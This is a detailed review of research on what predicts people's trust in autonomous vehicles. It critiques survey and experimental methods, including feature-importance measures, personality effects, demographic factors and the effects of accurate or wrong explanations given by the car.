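In the survey of young adults, everything except the risk and benefit questions predicted trust with 73.8% accuracy, yet adding all of it to the risk and benefit answers gained only 1.2 points. How much the other predictors matter depends on what "importance" means. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a predictor's value on its own, its value once all the others are available, and its Shapley value, which averages over all the combinations. The two ablations provide enough information to calculate all three for the two groups of questions, in percentage points of balanced accuracy:

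| Measure of importance | Risk and benefit questions | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used alone (gain over guessing) | 34.6 | 23.8 |
| Added last | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value (average of the two) | 23.3 | 12.5 |

Risk and benefit come first on every measure, which is good evidence that they are the best predictors in this survey. But their lead ranges from about two to one by Shapley value to ten to one when each group is added last. The full model beats guessing by 35.8 points, of which 22.6 could come from either group of questions. This overlap has two possible explanations.

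The other factors may work through beliefs about risk and benefit, as trust in technology companies would if it led people to expect fewer crashes. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example of such a chain, in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects the outcome. Each step passes on the previous value and adds the same amount of random variation. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds nothing to the prediction. Working through all six orders of the three variables gives Shapley values of 0.33 for X₁, 0.83 for X₂ and 1.83 for X₃. Yet raising either X₁ or X₃ by one unit would raise the outcome by one unit on average. If institutional trust is at the start of a chain like this, its low rank greatly understates the effect of changing it.

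Asymmetric Shapley values address this by using only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example, each of the three variables would then get a value of 1. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) finds clear differences between asymmetric and ordinary values when predictors are correlated. Researchers would already have to know which beliefs come first to use asymmetric values for trust.

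The other possibility is that nearly all the questions measure one general attitude, and people who like the idea of AVs answer favourably about safety, fun, fuel and the companies involved. Suppose every answer reflects this attitude plus noise, and any two answers correlate at 0.3. The average of 19 risk and benefit answers would measure the attitude with a reliability of 0.89. The average of five other answers would have a reliability of 0.68, but adding them to the 19 would raise the reliability only to 0.91. The five answers would then predict trust fairly well alone but add almost nothing to the 19, even if the factors they ask about had no influence on anyone's beliefs about risk.

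De Winter and Nordhoff's results fit this explanation. Their general factor correlated at 0.82 with the statement about trusting the car for everyday travel and at 0.83 with the one about its usefulness in daily life. The factor alone would make these two statements correlate at about 0.68 (0.82 × 0.83), higher than the 0.61 correlation between perceived benefit and trust in Ayoub and colleagues' survey. So a general attitude could produce a link of that size even if perceived benefit had no separate effect on trust.

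There is also evidence against a single attitude. Young adults with high and low trust differed only slightly in how much they worried about data privacy (d = −0.26) and in whether they thought AVs would help people who can't drive (d = 0.30), so respondents distinguish between some aspects of AVs. The common factor varies in size. De Winter and Nordhoff cite an earlier study of 7,755 people in which it accounted for only 19.6% of the variation. They expect it to be weaker among people who have used the product they are rating, unlike their own respondents, who had to imagine the car.

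Hurst and Sintov (2022), in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, found the same overlap between predictors, one of which was trust. They surveyed 455 Americans about their support for policies favourable to AVs. Background and familiarity explained 15% of the variation. Perceived risk, perceived benefit and general feelings about AVs explained another 63%, and trust then added only 3%. But adding trust cut the weight on feelings from 0.57 to 0.34 and halved the weight on risk. Trust therefore carried much of the same information as these opinions, and it might have looked far more important if the researchers had entered it first.

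Kaufman and colleagues considered whether answers about risk and benefit might obscure the role of other factors. They replied that personality, driving style and similar traits barely differed between the high-trust and low-trust groups, even when tested one at a time. This is a good answer for those traits but not for institutional trust, where even the smallest of the three differences, for trust in government, was considerable (d = 0.59).

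A general attitude probably explains most of the overlap among opinions about AVs themselves. A causal chain is more plausible for institutional trust, because an opinion of technology companies needn't have anything to do with cars. Several kinds of data would help to separate the two:

- **The same people over time.** If there is a chain, a fall in trust in technology companies should come before a rise in perceived risk, and that should come before a fall in trust in AVs. A general attitude would make all three move together. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, a survey with two waves six months apart, notes that links across waves are less exposed to common-method bias, though not immune, because the same people still answer in the same format.
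- **An unrelated question.** Researchers could ask for ratings of something that has no sensible connection with AVs. Any correlation with trust would give a rough idea of how much answering style contributes.
- **An experiment that changes one belief.** If people who learn that AVs cut emissions also start to think they are safer, the information has probably changed their general attitude.

### Problems in the analysis

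Both teams split trust into high and low. If trust scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the middle multiplies trust's correlation with each predictor by about 0.8, so each predictor explains roughly a third less of the variation in trust. This affects all the predictors about equally, so it shouldn't change their ranking much. Kaufman and colleagues didn't need to split the scores, since they used the unsplit ones to choose their predictors and could have predicted those directly.

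The split may matter more for the accuracy reported by Ayoub and colleagues. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an accuracy of 85.5% implies a correlation of about 0.90 between the model's predictions and people's trust ratings. A single question would need a reliability of at least 0.81 to allow a correlation that strong, which is high for one seven-point rating. The accuracy would be easier to explain if the team had left out people who gave the neutral answer.

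Kaufman and colleagues seem to have chosen their predictors using everyone's trust scores, including the test group's, but this probably inflated accuracy only slightly. The bias can be serious when researchers pick a few predictors from thousands of candidates, because some will fit the test group by luck. The team's filters removed very little, keeping about 40 of the 43 driving-style statements and all 13 questions about anxious thoughts at the wheel, although hardly any of these were related to trust.

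The ten combinations they report from linear discriminant analysis are harder to explain. The method finds directions that separate the group averages, and with two groups there is only one such direction, because two averages lie on a single line. Ten combinations would require at least eleven groups. The team may have treated each value of the unsplit trust score as its own group, or used a different method from the one it names. If the models really received only one combination, they could not have detected interactions between answers, and the SHAP ranking would mostly reflect the weights in a linear formula.

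In both surveys the best model led logistic regression by only about two percentage points, and among the young adults that lead is uncertain. The paper's recall figures are averages over the two trust groups, which is the same as balanced accuracy, so the two figures should match. They do for six of the seven models, but for logistic regression they are 85.7% and 84.0%. If 85.7% is correct, the random forest's lead almost disappears.

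Ayoub and colleagues found that benefit ratings correlated at 0.89 with their own SHAP values but at only 0.61 with trust, which they take as another sign that their tree model, XGBoost, captures relationships better than linear models do. The comparison can't establish this because the model calculates the SHAP value for benefit largely from the benefit rating. The two would therefore correlate strongly even if the model predicted trust badly.

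### Sharing credit among similar answers

When predictors are correlated, their SHAP ranks depend partly on how many similar questions the survey includes. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, illustrate this with extreme cases. If only one predictor affects the outcome but nine others are exact copies of it, each gets a tenth of the credit. Ablation also misses the predictor's importance, because removing any one of the ten does not make the predictions worse. In another case, a predictor that does not affect the outcome gets a large Shapley value because it duplicates predictors that do.

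Ayoub and colleagues asked one question about benefit and one about risk, so the importance of each was not split among similar questions. Kaufman and colleagues divided institutional trust into three questions, and a single question about all the institutions might have ranked higher than eighth. Because the ablations removed whole groups of questions, they are better evidence than the list of twenty factors.

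The order of similar predictors can also change by chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when predictors are collinear (carry much of the same information), no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every predictor in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they examined.

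The problem is worse for boosted trees such as XGBoost than for random forests. If two predictors are interchangeable, the one the first tree uses can get up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. Fear and nervousness correlated at 0.87, which gives a ratio of up to about four, so Ayoub and colleagues were right to drop one. At a correlation of 0.5 the ratio is at most about 1.3, which is too small to move benefit from first place in their ranking but enough to reorder knowledge, eagerness and excitement, whose main effects are nearly equal.

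Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order isn't stable. Kaufman and colleagues averaged over five, which helps, but still published a strict order. Reporting ranks 10 to 20 as roughly level would probably have been more accurate.

### Samples and causation

Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that low pay can reduce the quality of online workers' answers and that their screening may have missed some careless respondents. Risk and benefit also came first among the students, so their top ranking is unlikely to be a quirk of either group. But each team relied on ratings from a single questionnaire, so the agreement between their results does not help rule out common-method bias.

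Kaufman and colleagues argue that many of their findings probably apply to other groups, since there is no reason to think that only young adults care about safety or losing control. That argument is reasonable for the broad result but, as they acknowledge, much weaker for the exact ranking of factors, because a factor can only predict differences in trust if people in the sample differ on it.

Neither survey can establish what causes trust. Ayoub and colleagues write that an increase in risk "led to a decrease in trust", but they list the lack of repeated measurements as a limitation. Trust could also affect how people perceive risk, and Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Liao and Sundar on this effect. A person who distrusts AVs after seeing a video of a crash may rate every risk as higher, including hacking and bad weather, which had nothing to do with the crash. Reassuring that person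 about hacking would do little to restore their trust, even though worry about hacking was among the twenty best predictors.

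## Do personality, age, gender and driving style matter?

Personality, age and gender are weak predictors of trust in AVs. In a survey of 9,339 drivers, five major personality traits together accounted for only 7% of the differences in trust, and smaller studies differ on which traits matter. Where these factors do predict trust, trust is unlikely to be the cause, because distrusting AVs can't change someone's personality, age or gender. It might affect their beliefs about risk, since distrust can make a person rate every risk higher.

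### Personality

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a standard set of traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious and upset). Researchers generally expect neurotic people to trust automation less and people who score high on the other four to trust it more.

Results on personality are inconsistent. An online survey of 344 Americans about automation in general found the expected link with trust for three traits, the opposite link for extraversion, and no link for neuroticism. In another online study, 211 people, mainly from India and the United States, rated screens from an invented cycling app, and more open-minded participants trusted several of the screens less. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Chien and colleagues that links initial trust to agreeableness and conscientiousness. *Trusting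 the Machine* found that conscientious and neurotic people were less inclined to trust AI.

Few studies put people in a car. In *How personality, demographics, and technology affinity affect trust in autonomous vehicles*, Mosaferchi, Califano and Naddeo had 19 engineering students ride for ten minutes in a Level 2 vehicle that could hold its speed and path but couldn't detect obstacles. Nervous students trusted the vehicle less, and those with an affinity for technology trusted it more.

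The largest of these studies by far is *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles* (Nordhoff and Lehtonen, 2025), which surveyed 9,339 drivers in nine countries about Level 3 cars in February 2021. In this table, "more" means that people who score high on the trait trust more, and a dash means no reported link.

| Study | What people judged | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
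|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 344 US online workers | Automation in general | More | More | Less | More | – |
| 211 online workers | Screens from a cycling app | Less | – | More | More | – |
| *Trusting the Machine* | AI in general | – | Less | – | – | Less |
| Mosaferchi and colleagues | A Level 2 car | – | – | – | – | Less |
| Nordhoff and Lehtonen | Level 3 cars | More (0.08) | Less (−0.17) | More (0.06) | – (0.00) | Less (−0.20) |

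Chance could produce much of this disagreement. The extraversion result among the 344 Americans has a p-value of 0.025, which in a sample of that size implies a correlation of only about −0.12. If a trait's true correlation with trust were 0.1, a study of 344 people would detect it a bit less than half the time, and a study of 211 people about 30% of the time. The cycling-app study tested five traits against twelve screens, and about three of those 60 possible links would look significant even if personality had no effect. With 19 students, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant, so a study that small can only detect links much larger than those in the big survey.

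The studies also measure trust in different things and at different times. *Personality Affects Dispositional Trust and History-Based Trust in Different Ways* (Liang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dispositional trust from learned, or history-based, trust. A trait could matter for one and not the other.

### How strong are the links in the large survey?

The last row of the table gives standardised weights. A weight of −0.20 for neuroticism means that a person one standard deviation above average in neuroticism, and average in the other traits, trusts the car about 0.2 standard deviations less than average. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that explains 7% of the variation in trust would correctly place about 59% of people in the upper or lower half for trust, compared with 50% by guessing. In the same survey, the expected usefulness of the car correlated with trust at 0.49,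 which corresponds to about 24% of the variation.

Institutional trust may rank low because it works through beliefs about risk and benefit, but the same explanation accounts for little of personality's weak result here. Nordhoff and Lehtonen predicted trust from the five traits alone, so the 7% already includes any effect the traits have through beliefs.

A better argument for the importance of personality is that the survey measured the traits badly. The researchers asked two questions about each trait but kept only one, because the other didn't fit their model well enough. Neuroticism, for instance, was measured only by "gets nervous easily". If half the variation in each of these answers is noise, the traits themselves might explain roughly 14% of the variation in trust. That is considerably more than the survey found, but still much less than expected usefulness explains.

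The wording of the trust questions probably works in the other direction. Both were about negative reactions, namely whether people would be suspicious of the car and whether they would feel hesitant about using it, so someone who tends to agree with statements will look both nervous and distrustful. Nervous people trusted the car less (a correlation of −0.19) but expected it to be very slightly *more* useful (0.03), which hints at this effect because the usefulness statements were positive. If neuroticism really has the same link with both answers, and the tendency to agree pushes the two correlations apart by equal amounts, the real link would be about −0.08, less than half of what the survey found for trust. This assumption may well be wrong, but people agree with statements regardless of their content often enough that the −0.20 shouldn't be taken at face value.

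The only agreeableness statement left in the analysis, "I see myself as someone who is generally trusting", had almost no correlation with trust in the car (0.02). If a general readiness to trust explained much of the link between institutional trust and trust in AVs, people who call themselves trusting should also be less suspicious of the car. The tendency to agree with survey statements may hide a small positive link, but probably not a large one.

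Some researchers think that broad traits affect trust through narrower ones. In *What's Driving Me?*, Kraus, Scholz and Baumann (2021) arranged traits in three levels, tested this model in one study and replicated it in a second. According to Nordhoff and Lehtonen, agreeableness was associated with more trust in that research, but the expected negative effect of neuroticism did not appear. Even careful studies of the same technology therefore differ on which traits are linked to trust.

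### Culture and country

Traits may also matter more in some countries than in others. Neuroticism went with lower trust in all nine countries that Nordhoff and Lehtonen surveyed, but the weight ranged from −0.08 in Hungary to −0.57 in China. The five traits explained 37% of the variation in trust in China and between 2% and 11% everywhere else. With about a thousand people per country, chance can't explain a gap that large. A real cultural difference could, and so could a translation that gave "nervous" or "suspicious" a slightly different meaning. (The researchers' discussion names Brazil as the country with the strongest effect, but their own figures put it at −0.24, far behind China.)

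Agreeableness even changed direction, with a weight of 0.14 in France and −0.10 in China. This is another reason for small studies to disagree, since the patterns may differ between a sample that is half Indian and one that is American.

Within one country, people's cultural values are modestly linked to trust. Among the 344 Americans, those who saw people as equals trusted automation more, with a correlation of about 0.24, inferred from the p-value. Whether they put the group or the individual first made little difference. In Kaufman and colleagues' study of young adults, the cultural values of the high-trust and low-trust groups differed only slightly.

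### Young adults' traits

Kaufman and colleagues included far more traits than the Big Five. They cite earlier research, including work by Kraus and by Hohenberger, that connects trust in AVs to driving anxiety, self-esteem, the need for control and culture. In their own survey, none of the traits differed by a medium or large amount (a Cohen's d of 0.5 or more) between the high-trust and low-trust groups.

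This result is mostly compatible with the studies that found significant links. Suppose neuroticism correlates with trust at −0.20, as in the large survey. Splitting people into high-trust and low-trust halves would then give a small effect, with a d of about −0.3. Kaufman and colleagues could therefore have found the same link and correctly reported no medium difference. The disagreement is more about whether effects of that size are worth reporting than about how large they are.

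A few traits did rank fairly high once the team removed the risk and benefit questions. Two questions on need for closure (a preference for definite answers over ambiguity) came 10th and 11th, and need for control came 14th. These ranks don't show that risk and benefit beliefs had been hiding the traits' importance, because 12 of the top 20 predictors in the full model were risk and benefit questions. Removing those 12 could move a trait from 23rd to 11th even if the model relied on it no more than before.

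These traits may still matter a lot to a few people. Someone who hates giving up control might refuse to ride regardless of what they believe about crash statistics, and a group average or a mean SHAP value would not show this well.

### Driving style and driving anxiety

None of the driving-style questions ranked among the top 20 predictors of trust in Kaufman and colleagues' survey. This is slightly weaker evidence against an effect of driving style than it seems, because any predictive importance was split across many similar questions. Combining them into a few scores would have been a fairer test.

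Averaging the driving-style questions into one score probably wouldn't have changed the result much. If ten related questions each correlated with trust at 0.05 and with one another at 0.3, their average would correlate with trust at only 0.08. An ablation that removed all the driving-style questions together would settle the question for this sample, and the team could run it with its existing data.

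How people drive may matter more for which AV they like than for whether they trust AVs. Nordhoff and Lehtonen cite a study in which people who seek thrills found an AV that drove aggressively natural, while people who avoid thrills did not. The survey of young adults described a generic AV with no driving style, so it couldn't detect a match or mismatch between the AV's style and the respondent's.

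Driving anxiety also had little connection with trust among the young adults, despite the earlier findings. One reason may be that it has two opposite effects. A person who panics on motorways may fear any car, including one with no driver, but may also be glad not to have to drive. These effects could nearly cancel out on average, even though anxiety affects many individuals. Asking separately about fear of driving and fear of being driven would help, but the usual questionnaires don't do this.

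### Age

Older people tend to trust AVs somewhat less, at least in surveys. Years of driving, which stood in for age in Ayoub and colleagues' survey, accounted for about 6% of the variation in trust (a correlation of −0.24). The pattern isn't consistent across technologies. Among the 344 Americans asked about automation in general, only those aged 39 to 54 stood out as less trusting after adjusting for gender, values and agreeableness. Some earlier studies of adaptive cruise control and medication aids found that older adults relied on automation more than younger ones, but this may be because they had more trouble noticing its mistakes rather than because they thought better of it.

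A student sample can't show an age effect because students are nearly all the same age. In Nordhoff and Lehtonen's survey, the standard deviation of drivers' ages was 13.8 years. If it was about three years among Kaufman and colleagues' participants, a correlation with age of −0.24 in the general public would shrink to about −0.05 in their sample, and age would look irrelevant even if each year made just as much difference.

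Age may partly be a proxy for knowledge of technology and openness to it, as Kaufman and colleagues suggested, or for worry about crashes. Ayoub and colleagues' model included all three, and years of driving still ranked sixth by main effect, which suggests that they don't explain the whole age difference. But each was measured with a single question. Adjusting for a noisy measure of knowledge removes only part of the effect of knowledge, and the rest would appear as an effect of age. Driving experience may also contribute, since a person who has driven safely for 40 years may see less need for a car that drives itself, but it is hard to separate from age in surveys. Experiments that put younger and older drivers in cars of differing reliability can at least show whether the two groups respond differently to the same car.

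### Gender

Women often report less trust in driverless cars than men, and in several surveys they worry more about the equipment failing. The students in the Level 2 car followed this pattern, but Mosaferchi and colleagues had too few of them for the finding to be strong evidence. The gap seems to disappear when the subject is automation or AI in general. It was absent among the 344 Americans, and *Trusting the Machine* found no significant difference between men and women in readiness to trust AI.

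One explanation is that gender stands in for beliefs about physical risk, which come up when people picture a car but not when they picture software. The survey of young adults doesn't clearly support this. Gender rose from outside the top 20 to 13th when Kaufman and colleagues removed the risk and benefit questions, but removing 12 higher-ranked questions would by itself lift gender from 25th to 13th. The change in rank for need for closure is misleading for the same reason.

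To test whether risk beliefs explain the gap in trust between men and women, researchers could measure the gap across all participants, then again among men and women who gave the same risk ratings. If the second gap is much smaller, risk beliefs probably explain most of the difference.

In Ayoub and colleagues' survey, gender added little to the model's predictions of trust once the other answers were included. A designer who knows what worries riders therefore has little reason to ask their gender.

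### Do the meta-analyses agree?

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) combines the results of many studies on all kinds of automation. It keeps two kinds of result separate. Group comparisons, such as trained users against untrained ones, give a standardised effect size called g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Correlational studies measure a factor in every participant and relate it to trust.

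| Factors | Group comparisons (g) | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| All | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The person's characteristics matter nearly as much as the machine's in group comparisons, but much less in correlations. The correlation with trust is 0.41 for the machine's characteristics, which corresponds to 17% of the variation in trust, and 0.16 for the person's, which corresponds to less than 3%.

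Much of the difference could come from how researchers choose their groups. If a trait correlates with trust at 0.16, comparing everyone above the median with everyone below it would give an effect size of about 0.26. Comparing only the top and bottom quarters would give about 0.41, and comparing the top and bottom tenths about 0.56, although the trait is equally important in all three cases. Group comparisons can therefore produce an effect size of 0.49 from a factor that predicts very little across the whole population.

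Experiments on the machine have a similar problem, because the researcher decides how unreliable the bad version is. A detector that is right 60% of the time will look much worse next to one that is right 99% of the time than next to one that is right 70%. Common-method bias may also have inflated the correlation of 0.41. The two columns also come from different sets of studies, 30 for the group comparisons and 16 for the correlations, so they may not cover the same factors.

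The correlation of 0.16 better indicates how much personal characteristics help predict trust, and it is close to the weights for conscientiousness and neuroticism in the survey of drivers. The two agree only roughly, because "human factors" includes more than personality.

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan et al., 2021) draws on 65 articles about chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Characteristics of the person, the AI and the shared situation all predicted trust significantly. Personal characteristics therefore have some effect on average, but we can't tell from significance alone whether that effect is as small as in the surveys of drivers.

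### Can traits predict how trust changes?

Personality could affect how people react to a machine's mistakes more than how much they trust it at first. *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024) tested this with 130 people in a simulated surveillance task. They tracked a target while an automated detector warned them of threats, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The detector was right only 62% to 70% of the time.

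The researchers sorted people into three types. The 91 "Bayesian decision-makers" had fairly high trust, which they adjusted steadily in line with the detector's performance. The 25 "disbelievers" had little trust in it throughout, while the 14 "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down. Disbelievers were the most neurotic and expected the least from automation. Oscillators were the most extraverted and cheerful, and agreed most with traditional views of men and women.

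In a follow-up, the researchers trained models to predict a person's type from seven characteristics that had differed between the types. A random forest classified 73.1% of the test group correctly, with an average F1 score of 0.64, weighted by the size of each type. They concluded that personal characteristics can effectively predict how trust will develop.

This conclusion is hard to accept because labelling everyone a Bayesian decision-maker would be almost as accurate as the forest. That label would be right for 70% of the whole sample. In the test group of 26 people, it would be right for about 18 (69.2%), while the forest classified 19 correctly. Labelling everyone this way would give an F1 score of about 0.57.

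The researchers preferred the forest to their other models because it correctly identified 20 of the 25 disbelievers and 12 of the 14 oscillators. But those counts cover the whole study, including the people whose data trained the model. The test group would have had about five disbelievers and three oscillators. The published figures are all consistent with a forest that classified everyone in the training data correctly but only one of those eight people. Five-fold cross-validation within the training data gave 74.9% accuracy, a little better than guessing, but the researchers had picked the seven characteristics using all 130 people, which biases this result in the models' favour.

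Two of the seven characteristics, expecting automation to improve one's performance and expecting it to be nearly perfect, are beliefs about automation rather than traits. Expecting better performance was one of the two most important predictors in the forest model, along with neuroticism.

Similar types also appear among drivers. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) sorted people in a driving simulator into believers, oscillators and disbelievers, and predicted each person's type with 89% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.90. It measured personality, emotions and several kinds of trust. If the model used any of the trust ratings, it was partly predicting trust from trust, so the 89% can't be credited to personality.

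Drivers who seem to be believers after one session may not still be believers months later. In *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues ran two simulator experiments on trust, neuroticism and takeover warnings. They found that drivers' trust rose during short-term use but had dropped when they measured it again after four months.

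## What changes trust when researchers vary the car or the situation?

Trust in an AV falls sharply when the car makes mistakes, including mistakes in the explanations it gives passengers. Correct explanations raised trust in some experiments, mainly when they came before the car acted, but made little difference in others. Danger on the road usually lowers trust too. Nearly all the participants in these experiments judged videos, written stories or simulated drives, so they risked nothing if the car failed.

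### Wrong explanations for correct driving

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when an AV drives well but explains its driving incorrectly. The 232 participants were similar to those in the survey of young adults, with a mean age of 23.6 and about 74% women. They watched 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated AV in scenes ranging from parallel parking to avoiding a driver who had run a red light.

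Each person watched nine randomly chosen scenes in three versions each, for a total of 27 videos. The versions differed only in the car's explanation of its driving, which appeared on the dashboard and was read aloud by a synthetic voice. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third gave the wrong action too, merging right instead of braking.

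After each video, participants rated their comfort in relying on the AV, which the team used as its measure of trust, and three other outcomes:

| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the AV (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the AV instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
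| Confidence in the AV's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

These are large effects. The published standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Between the first and last columns, comfort therefore fell by about 0.7 standard deviations and confidence in the driving by about 0.9.

The researchers were surprised that confidence in the driving fell, since the driving was the same. But a passenger who hears "cyclist" when a pedestrian is crossing has some reason to doubt that the car can tell them apart. Losing confidence makes the passenger's trust better calibrated if the same software detects pedestrians and writes the explanations, but if the two systems are separate, the passenger trusts the driving too little. The team suggests separate indicators for the two systems, but acknowledges that these could mislead people if the systems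 are connected.

Kaufman and colleagues' results also give little support to their advice that designers get the action right before the reason. A wrong reason alone lowered comfort by 1.11 points, and adding a wrong action lowered it by only another 0.77. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two errors because it had no version with a wrong action and a correct reason, which the team considered implausible. Participants who were asked afterwards what had influenced their choices rated the accuracy of the two parts as almost equally important (3.96 and 3.91 out of 5).

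The best evidence for the advice comes from comparing different wrong actions. Those that would have caused a crash if the car had actually carried them out lowered confidence in the driving by 0.45 points more than the others did. According to the paper's discussion, people were also "far less comfortable" in these cases, but the difference in comfort was 0.38 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

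All these effects are probably larger than they would be on a real ride. Participants saw the same scene three times with only the explanation changing, which made the errors easy to spot and the purpose of the study easy to guess. The team says the repetition may have affected the ratings and suggests showing each scene only once in future studies.

### How the team estimated the effects

Twenty-seven ratings from one person are not like single ratings from 27 people, because some people give high ratings to everything. Some scenes also make any car look good. The team therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which for each outcome is:

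rating = b₀ + b₁ × (wrong reason) + b₂ × (wrong action and reason) + person + scene + error

Each term in brackets is 1 when the video has that kind of explanation and 0 otherwise, so b₀ is the average rating for accurate explanations. "Person" is how far a participant's ratings tend to lie above or below the average, and "scene" is the same measure for each scene. For comfort, b₁ is −1.08 and b₂ is −1.85, close to the simple differences between the averages. All the differences between the three versions were significant at p < 0.001 for all four outcomes.

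The model accounts for differences in people's general level of comfort but assumes that an error reduces everyone's comfort by the same amount. It makes a similar assumption about scenes. These assumptions make the estimates look somewhat more precise than they are. This is harmless for an effect 29 times its standard error, but it matters for the smaller effects of the driving situation.

### Harm and difficulty

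Participants also rated each scene's risk of harm and how difficult it would be to drive in. The team removed three scenes because the car drove imperfectly in them, and added the average harm and difficulty ratings of the other 24 to the model.

Harm and difficulty had opposite effects on reliance. The share of people who would rely on the AV was 7.4 percentage points lower for each additional point of harm between equally difficult scenes, and 6.0 percentage points higher for each additional point of difficulty between equally harmful ones. More harmful scenes also lowered comfort (by 0.43 points) and confidence in the driving (by 0.22), while difficulty had no significant effect on either.

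The researchers suggest that people compare the car with themselves. People want to be in control where someone could get hurt, because a malfunction there is worse. When the driving is hard, they may doubt that they could do better than the car. Their explanation is plausible, but harm and difficulty usually rise together (their correlation was 0.69). For a scene that scores a point higher on both, the two effects nearly cancel out, leaving a drop of 1.4 percentage points. The researchers also didn't assign harm and difficulty at random. A scene with a child on a crossing differs from a parking manoeuvre in many other ways, and with only 24 scenes it is hard to separate the effects of two such closely related ratings.

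The situation also seemed to change how much an error mattered. A wrong reason lowered comfort less in more harmful scenes and more in difficult ones. The smaller drop in harmful scenes doesn't seem to be because comfort was already too low to fall much further. If it were, the pattern should be at least as strong for the worse errors, but it was absent there. These tests treat over 5,000 ratings as nearly independent evidence about a pattern across only 24 scenes, so the result could easily be due to chance.

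### Prior trust and expertise

Before the videos, participants answered four questions about their trust in AVs and three about their knowledge of them. The two scores correlated at 0.58. People with more initial trust gave higher average ratings of comfort (a correlation of 0.52), confidence in the driving (0.51) and satisfaction with the explanations (0.49), and were more likely to choose to rely on the AV (0.30). Self-rated knowledge correlated less strongly with the three ratings, at 0.35 to 0.38. Yet participants rated prior knowledge as the least important of seven influences on their choices, so people may be poor judges of what shapes their trust.

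When participants answered the trust questions again at the end, their answers had not changed significantly, although two-thirds of the videos had contained wrong explanations. The only significant change was that people felt they understood less well why AVs make decisions. The sample of 232 was probably large enough to detect an average change of about 0.2 standard deviations, so any effect on general trust was small.

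Errors can therefore greatly reduce trust in a particular car at a particular moment while barely affecting trust in AVs in general. Participants may have blamed the simulated car, or a few minutes of video may have done little to change opinions formed over years. A survey question about AVs "in general", like the one Ayoub and colleagues asked, might have missed the effect of explanation errors entirely.

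### Is an explanation better than silence?

That experiment can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none, because every video included an explanation. *Look who’s talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations with silence in a simulator that behaved like a Level 4 car. Its 32 participants each took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive. The car gave no explanations in one drive, gave them seven seconds before acting in another, and gave them within a second after acting in a third. In the fourth, it gave its reason and asked for permission to act.

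Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as predictability and reliability. Trust was significantly higher when the explanation came first than with no explanation (p = 0.013), a later explanation (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). But average trust across the two drives with explanations was not significantly different from trust in the silent drive (p = 0.482). Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly between the four drives either.

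Du and colleagues conclude that an explanation raises trust only if it comes before the car acts. They point out that earlier studies fit this pattern, including one by Körber and colleagues in which explanations after a takeover request improved people's understanding but not their trust. This may be because an explanation given afterward comes too late to keep the passenger from being startled.

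Each type of explanation was paired with different events, which weakens the design. In the silent drive, a vehicle ahead swerved, whereas in the drive with early explanations, the car slowed behind an oversized vehicle and pulled over for the police. If the swerving vehicle was more alarming, it could have lowered trust in the silent drive even if the lack of explanations had no effect. Using every event equally often with each type of explanation would have avoided this problem.

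Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that explained before acting. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they put the drive with permission requests about level with the one with early explanations, and above the other two. People may feel safer with a car that asks, even if they think less of its abilities, because a veto reduces what can go wrong.

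### What should the car explain?

The content of a message matters as well as its timing. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked automatically to avoid collisions. Automatic braking is driver assistance, so the results apply only indirectly to AVs. About a second before the car braked, a voice told some students what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), others why ("Obstacle ahead"), and others both. A fourth group heard nothing.

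Students who heard the reason, whether or not they also heard the action, rated the car higher on the adjectives "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable". They averaged 24.3 out of 40, compared with 21.4 for the others, a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations. The paper treats this score as trust, although a car can be dominant or helpful without being trustworthy.

Students who heard only the action drove worst, straying over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for students who heard both parts. This was the only one of six driving measures that showed a significant effect. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully.

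The paper also reports that hearing both parts of the message made drivers feel worst, which would make the safest message the least pleasant. This finding is unreliable because higher scores are supposed to mean better feelings, yet the group described as feeling worst has the higher average (15.6 against 11.8). The reported p-value of less than 0.001 is also wrong, since F(1, 60) = 5.90 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

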